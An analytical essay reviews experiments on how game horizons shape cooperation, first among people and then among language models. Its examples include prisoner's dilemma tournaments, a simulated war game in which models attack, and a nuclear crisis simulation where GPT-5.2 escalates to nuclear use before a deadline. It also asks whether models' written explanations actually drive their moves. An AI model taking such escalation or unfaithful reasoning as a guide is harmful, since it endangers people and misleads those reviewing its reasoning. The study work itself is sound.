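The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. Among players who were level with their rival in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

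The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and is no longer so (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. In the simpler models, the estimate has the opposite sign. The pattern also reverses in the full model among players who had just chosen Unsafe, as they were somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. The experimenters looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

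Players who are behind may also choose Unsafe because they have given up on the prize, rather than because they fear losing. Unsafe pays more in every round, and a player who goes on to lose faces no risk of a setback. This incentive comes from the design of the experiment, since a developer that was far behind in a real race could still cause an accident.

The experimenters also fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The model reproduces the overall pattern, but the best fit requires a lot of noise. At that noise level, a player comparing its strategy with one that earns 50 points more would switch only 62% of the time. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people chose their strategies for the payoffs.

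### The horizon that never changed

All three treatments used the same stopping rule, so the experiment cannot show how a longer or shorter horizon would affect play. Some races lasted longer than others, but only by chance, and the players could not know in advance how long a race would last.

Based on the payoffs, the horizon could matter. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and both players have chosen Safe for four rounds. One chooses Unsafe in round five and then returns to Safe. If there is a sixth round, the other responds with one Unsafe choice and then also returns to Safe, so they tie.

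| Chance of another round | Expected earnings if both stay Safe | Expected earnings from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (as in the experiment) | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| 95% | 74.0 | 72.9 |

At 80%, breaching is worthwhile because the race may end before the rival can respond. At 95%, the race is unlikely to end that soon, so the risk of a setback outweighs the possible gain. An experimenter could run both versions and see whether people's choices differ. If the maximum risk were 60%, breaching would still be slightly better at 95%, so the test would need either a higher maximum risk or a longer expected race.

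### From minutes to years

A frontier AI race differs from these experiments in how much practice the players get. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how first-round cooperation would change with experience in a game with an ordinary threshold of 0.33.

| Continuation probability | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

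Beginners barely respond to the length of the future, while people who have played 14 times respond strongly. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, another study by Dal Bó and Fréchette, each subject played between 23 and 77 games. The leaders of AI companies can learn from one model release to the next, but they will not get to replay the race to superintelligence. Their behaviour may therefore be closer to that of the beginners in the first column, which the theory predicts least well. That could be good news in a contest with a known end, where beginners often cooperate even though backward induction implies that they should not. In an open-ended contest, a long future may support less restraint than the thresholds imply.

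Laboratory subjects are also told the chance of another round, and in most of these games they see the other player's move immediately. Developers have to guess both. Aoyagi and Fréchette found in 2004 that cooperation declined as information about the other player became noisier. This fits the argument for verification, though a noisy signal on a screen is much simpler than a secret training run.

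Laboratory experiments are better evidence of how people reason than of how patient they are. Whether someone expects a rival to retaliate, or sees that a last round invites defection, doesn't obviously depend on whether the next round is a minute or a year away. But the delay does affect how much they care about the next round's payoff, and Jacquet and colleagues' longest delay for a personal reward was only a matter of weeks. For companies, hurdle rates remain better evidence of patience, despite their faults. Experimenters could learn more about patience by running one round a month and paying subjects after each. Subjects would then have to give up money today to protect an agreement that paid them next month.

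## Experiments with language models

A researcher can change the horizon of a game between language models by rewriting one sentence of their instructions. The models have no money at stake and nothing to wait for, so these experiments, like those with people, vary the continuation probability (q) or the number of rounds left (N) and provide almost no evidence about patience (δ). The models' training data also include the game theory that the experiments are meant to test, a problem that is less serious with ordinary volunteers.

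### Games that may end after any round

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the same payoffs as in the table for developers A and B. Each prompt stated the chance that the match would end after the current round. In six of the tournaments, two copies each of an OpenAI model and a Google model competed against two copies each of ten standard strategies, such as tit for tat and grim trigger. Each of these tournaments had five phases. Every entrant played every other, and strategies that scored well in one phase received more copies in the next.

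With these payoffs, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if q is at least 0.5. An ending chance of 10% or 25% gives a q of 0.9 or 0.75, while an ending chance of 75% gives a q of 0.25. The table shows a player's expected payoffs against a rival that follows grim trigger, and how often two of the models cooperated. The expected payoffs ignore the limit of 30 rounds per match.

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected points from always cooperating | Expected points from always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
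|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

At 75%, Gemini did what the theory recommends and grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini as becoming more cooperative as the chance of a match ending after each round rose. Much of the increase may reflect the shorter matches. When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three moves in four are opening moves, compared with one in ten when the chance is 10%. A player that always opens by cooperating and sometimes retaliates later will cooperate in a larger share of its moves when matches are short, even if it ignores the chance of ending. Shorter matches can't explain Gemini's 2% cooperation rate, because Gemini must have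 defected on nearly all its opening moves.

Gemini's smaller drop, from 85% to 77%, is harder to interpret. By the last phase of the 10% tournament, the strategies that defected at random or on every second move had died out. Both survived throughout the 25% tournament, so Gemini had more defections to retaliate against. Each tournament was also run only once, so how much the results would vary by chance is unknown.

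The models wrote a short explanation before every move, almost 32,000 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models check a tenth of these explanations for references to the chance of the game ending or the number of rounds remaining. Their paper gives two conflicting sets of figures. In one, Gemini mentioned the horizon in about 95% of its explanations and OpenAI's models in 76%. In the other, which is broken down by tournament type, the totals are 70% and 58%.

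| Chance of ending | Gemini mentioned the horizon | OpenAI mentioned the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 58% |
| 25% | 55% | 43% |
| 75% | 99% | 30% |

The last OpenAI figure comes from only ten explanations. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played only in the seventh tournament, where the chance of ending was 10%. The horizon came up in every one of its explanations that was checked, and it cooperated in 96% of its moves.

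A model can mention the horizon without drawing the right conclusion from it. In one match, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance of ending, then cooperated to build trust for later rounds. Gemini's choices were more closely related to its remarks. When the chance of ending was 25%, it cooperated in 63% of moves where it mentioned the horizon and 82% of moves where it didn't. But a rival's defections could have prompted both the remark and the retaliation, so this difference doesn't show that thinking about the horizon changed the move.

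### An announced last period

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared an unknown horizon with a known one. In each period, two players choose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. Attacking takes the place of fast development. The prompt ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma but gives no numerical payoffs.

Four models each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, or treatments, for 80 games per treatment. In the basic treatment, the prompt described the number of periods as unknown. In another, it specified exactly ten periods. The actual limit was ten in both, so these two treatments differed only in what the players knew. The other two treatments kept the unknown horizon and added either a third player or a channel for public messages.

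The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war, meaning that at least one player attacked. The figures for each model follow from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Unknown horizon | Ten announced periods | Unknown, three players | Unknown, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 100 | 95 | 30 |
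| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 100 | 81 | 43 |

Announcing the end raised the war rate from 65% to 100%, but about 70% of that increase came from Sonnet, which went from no wars to war in every game. The other three models were already fighting in 87% of their games, so their rate could rise by at most 13 percentage points. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence of a horizon effect in Sonnet and much weaker evidence in the others.

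Wars also began later under the announced end, after an average of 1.70 peaceful periods, compared with 0.02 in the basic treatment. These averages leave out the 28 basic games in which nobody ever attacked, so they don't show that a known end helped to keep the peace. If each of those games counts as ten peaceful periods, the average across all games is 3.5 with an unknown horizon and 1.7 with a known one.

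Backward induction is usually taken to imply an attack in the first period. Of the 80 games with an announced end, 60 ended in that period, only nine more than in the basic treatment. In 18 of the other 20, war began between periods three and nine. Sonnet played 20 games in this treatment, so it may account for all the late wars, but Chupilkin doesn't report the timing by model. If Sonnet does account for them, it behaved rather like experienced human players, who often cooperate for several rounds and defect before a known end.

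### Deadlines in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention, which they were free to ignore. Both then chose simultaneously from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

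Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline built into the scenario. The table excludes the games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Open-ended: won, lost | Deadline: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6, 0 (100%) | 2, 4 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0, 4 (0%) | 6, 2 (75%) |
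| Gemini 3 Flash | 1, 3 (25%) | 3, 5 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline than in games without one. Payne scores actions on a scale where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest score per game rose from 175 to 900. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the last turn before the deadline. A random accident built into the simulation escalated this to all-out war. GPT-5.2's only other all-out war also resulted from an accident, so it never deliberately chose that option.

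Claude's behavior changed much less. Its highest score was typically around 850 with or without a deadline. Three of its four losses under a deadline were to GPT-5.2, which it had beaten in all three of their open-ended games. Claude's fall and GPT-5.2's rise therefore come largely from the same games.

There were also very few games. If deadlines made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-5.2's would still arise by chance about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents in the open-ended games than in those with a deadline. Three of its four open-ended games were against Claude, which had the best overall record, while five of its eight games with a deadline were against Gemini, which had the worst.

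The main problem is that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, and a larger sample wouldn't solve it. Most of GPT-5.2's open-ended games concerned a shift in the balance of power or the credibility of an alliance. Its games with a deadline included scenarios about the survival of its regime and the fear of a nuclear first strike. A model that escalated because its regime was in danger would produce the same pattern even if it ignored the deadline. In one of the games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that both "existential framing and time pressure" might be biasing its judgment.

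Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario details, but argues that the shift was too consistent across scenarios for those details to explain it. Running every scenario both with and without the deadline would be a better test.

Even then, the result would be weak evidence on whether a known end undermines cooperation, because Payne's simulation also determines the winner at the deadline. A player that is behind has less to lose as the deadline approaches, which gives it a separate reason to gamble.

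### Models and people in the same AI race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* compared seven models with 340 people who had played the laboratory race between Safe and Unsafe development. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
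| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but its pattern of play was different. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of people's choices but was only weakly related to GPT-5.4-nano's. About half of that model's races matched none of the 11 common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the people. GPT-5-nano was far more uniform, with 95% of its races falling into three patterns. A simulation that filled an industry with copies of one model could therefore miss most of the variety among real rivals.

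Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. In responding to this risk, it followed the payoffs more closely than people did.

The models' choices also depended heavily on the character they were asked to play. A sentence describing a company's executive as cautious or bold changed the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Asking a model to act as a "farsighted executive" would therefore probably show how it follows that instruction rather than how far ahead it normally plans.

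Like the human experiment, the study used the same stopping rule in every condition, so it can't show how the horizon affects play.

### What the prompt leaves open

An experiment on planning horizons is valid only if the prompt gives the players the information they need. Chupilkin's basic prompt uses the word "unknown", which does not give a continuation probability, q. A model might assume that the game will probably end after the next period or that it will last for hundreds of periods. The war rate of 65% therefore reflects whatever values of q the models assumed, which nobody measured.

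The prompt also doesn't say whether the players receive a payoff for every peaceful period or only one, based on how the game ends, which makes a large difference. Suppose the players receive the payoffs in the developers' table each period until an attack ends the game. Peace can then last if q is at least 0.4, because the stream of 3s is worth at least as much as a single 5. If the players know that period ten is the last, both attack in that period and get 1 each. A player in period nine can therefore expect 3 + 1 = 4 from waiting and 5 from attacking, so both attack then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

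If the reward for attacking alone is reduced from 5 to 3.5, the ranking stays the same, but waiting in period nine is worth 4 and attacking only 3.5. Peace can therefore last until the final period, even though both players know when that is.

| How the players are paid | Unknown horizon | Ten announced periods |
|---|---|---|
| Once, for the final outcome | attack at once | attack at once |
| Every period, 5 for attacking alone | peace can last if q is at least 0.4 | attack at once |
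| Every period, 3.5 for attacking alone | peace can last if q is at least 0.14 | peace can last through period nine |

All three rows fit the prompt, but announcing the end has the effect that the experiment was designed to find only in the second. A model that attacked in both treatments might have fully understood the horizon and assumed a single payment. Chupilkin left out numerical payoffs so that the results wouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of them, but the correct response to the announced end depends on their values.

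Telling a model the probability that a game will end doesn't guarantee that the model will use it correctly. In a tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini once cooperated after calculating that it should expect four rounds, which would be right for a 25% chance. Payne and Alloui-Cros found the error because they had asked for explanations, without which Gemini would have seemed to ignore the horizon.

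*Humans Are More Diverse* shows that details with no strategic meaning can also affect play. One test replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the same race through different stories. Six stories changed play relative to a neutral version when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. In another test, Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61% when a card spelled out the immediate consequences of each choice without changing the rules, though the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. If swapping two letters can change the results, announcing "exactly ten periods" might also change them for reasons unrelated to planning.

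To guard against this, the prompt in a horizon experiment could state the continuation probability, give numerical payoffs and explain that they add up across rounds. Before the first move, the researcher could ask the model how many more rounds it expects and what a given sequence of moves would earn. The researcher could then present the same game with different stories and labels. An effect that persisted through those changes would be much easier to attribute to the horizon.

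### Planning, recall or wording

A model's choice to defect near the known end of a game looks the same whether the model worked out the consequences, had seen the textbook answer, or was responding to words in the prompt that make defection more likely.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall can't explain their results, since the opponents and the chance of a match ending varied, and no text could contain the right move for every situation. This rules out copying moves from a known match, but the models could still have recalled a general rule. One of the best-known lessons about the repeated prisoner's dilemma is that people should cooperate when the future is long and defect when it is short. The tournaments used the standard payoffs, and the models' explanations named the prisoner's dilemma and tit for tat.

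The explanations in Chupilkin's experiment look even more like recall. When the end was announced, Gemini concluded that attacking from the start was the only subgame-perfect strategy, and GPT-5 also cited backward induction. That is correct for a standard prisoner's dilemma with a known end, where play continues after a defection. But in Chupilkin's game an attack ends the game, and if payoffs accumulate over rounds, the ranking in the prompt isn't enough to prove this. The models may have assumed a single payment instead. Attacking at once would then be correct, but it would be equally correct with an unknown horizon.

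The version with a payoff of 3.5 could help to distinguish planning from recall. Suppose the prompt gives the payoffs and says that they are summed over ten periods. A player that keeps the peace until the last period gets 28 if its rival does the same, while attacking at once gets at most 3.5. If the rival will either wait too or attack immediately, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that it waits is at least 4%. A model that attacked in period one and cited backward induction would probably be repeating a familiar argument without checking whether it applied.

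Some models may be unable to do the necessary calculations. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested the comprehension of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't among the seven it compared with people.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Finding the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
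| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

Looking even a few moves ahead requires the last three skills. This model could state the rules of the race almost perfectly and still be unable to plan reliably in it. Larger models may do much better, but correct answers about the rules wouldn't be enough to show it.

A model's stated reasons can help explain its move only if they influence it. Payne and Alloui-Cros believe they do, because the models wrote each explanation before the move and the explanations tended to match the moves. Gemini cooperated in the one case where it had greatly overestimated the length of the match, which supports this view. But this is a single example, and a model could also produce an explanation to fit a move it was already likely to make.

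The models' explanations in Chupilkin's experiment are weaker evidence, because the prompt asks for the action first and the reasoning last. A model that answers in that order has already chosen its action when it starts to explain. It may have reasoned before answering, but the published explanation need not match that reasoning. Only 27% of the explanations under the announced end used backward induction, compared with 1% in the basic treatment, even though every game ended in war.

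A more direct test would be to alter the model's reasoning and see whether its move changes. An experimenter could take an explanation that correctly gives the expected number of rounds as 1.3, change the figure to four, and ask the model to continue from there. If the model then cooperated much more often, its estimate of the horizon would be affecting its choice, but if nothing changed, the estimate would probably have no effect.

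The experiments also give conflicting results on which company's models are more cooperative. Payne sees parallels between the models' styles in the tournaments and in the nuclear crisis. But GPT-4o mini cooperated even when the match was almost certain to end, while war broke out in 96% of GPT-5's games across Chupilkin's four treatments. Claude Sonnet started no wars in Chupilkin's basic game, yet Claude Sonnet 4 threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its appearances in Payne's crisis. Both the rules and the model generations differed between experiments, so these results can't show which was responsible.

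Most of the evidence concerns language models that now have successors, including all those in the tournaments and the nuclear crisis, GPT-5, and both Claude models in the August race study. Chupilkin doesn't specify which versions of Sonnet and Gemini played, so if Sonnet kept the peace for all ten periods in a repeat of the experiment, a researcher couldn't tell whether the different result came from using a newer version.
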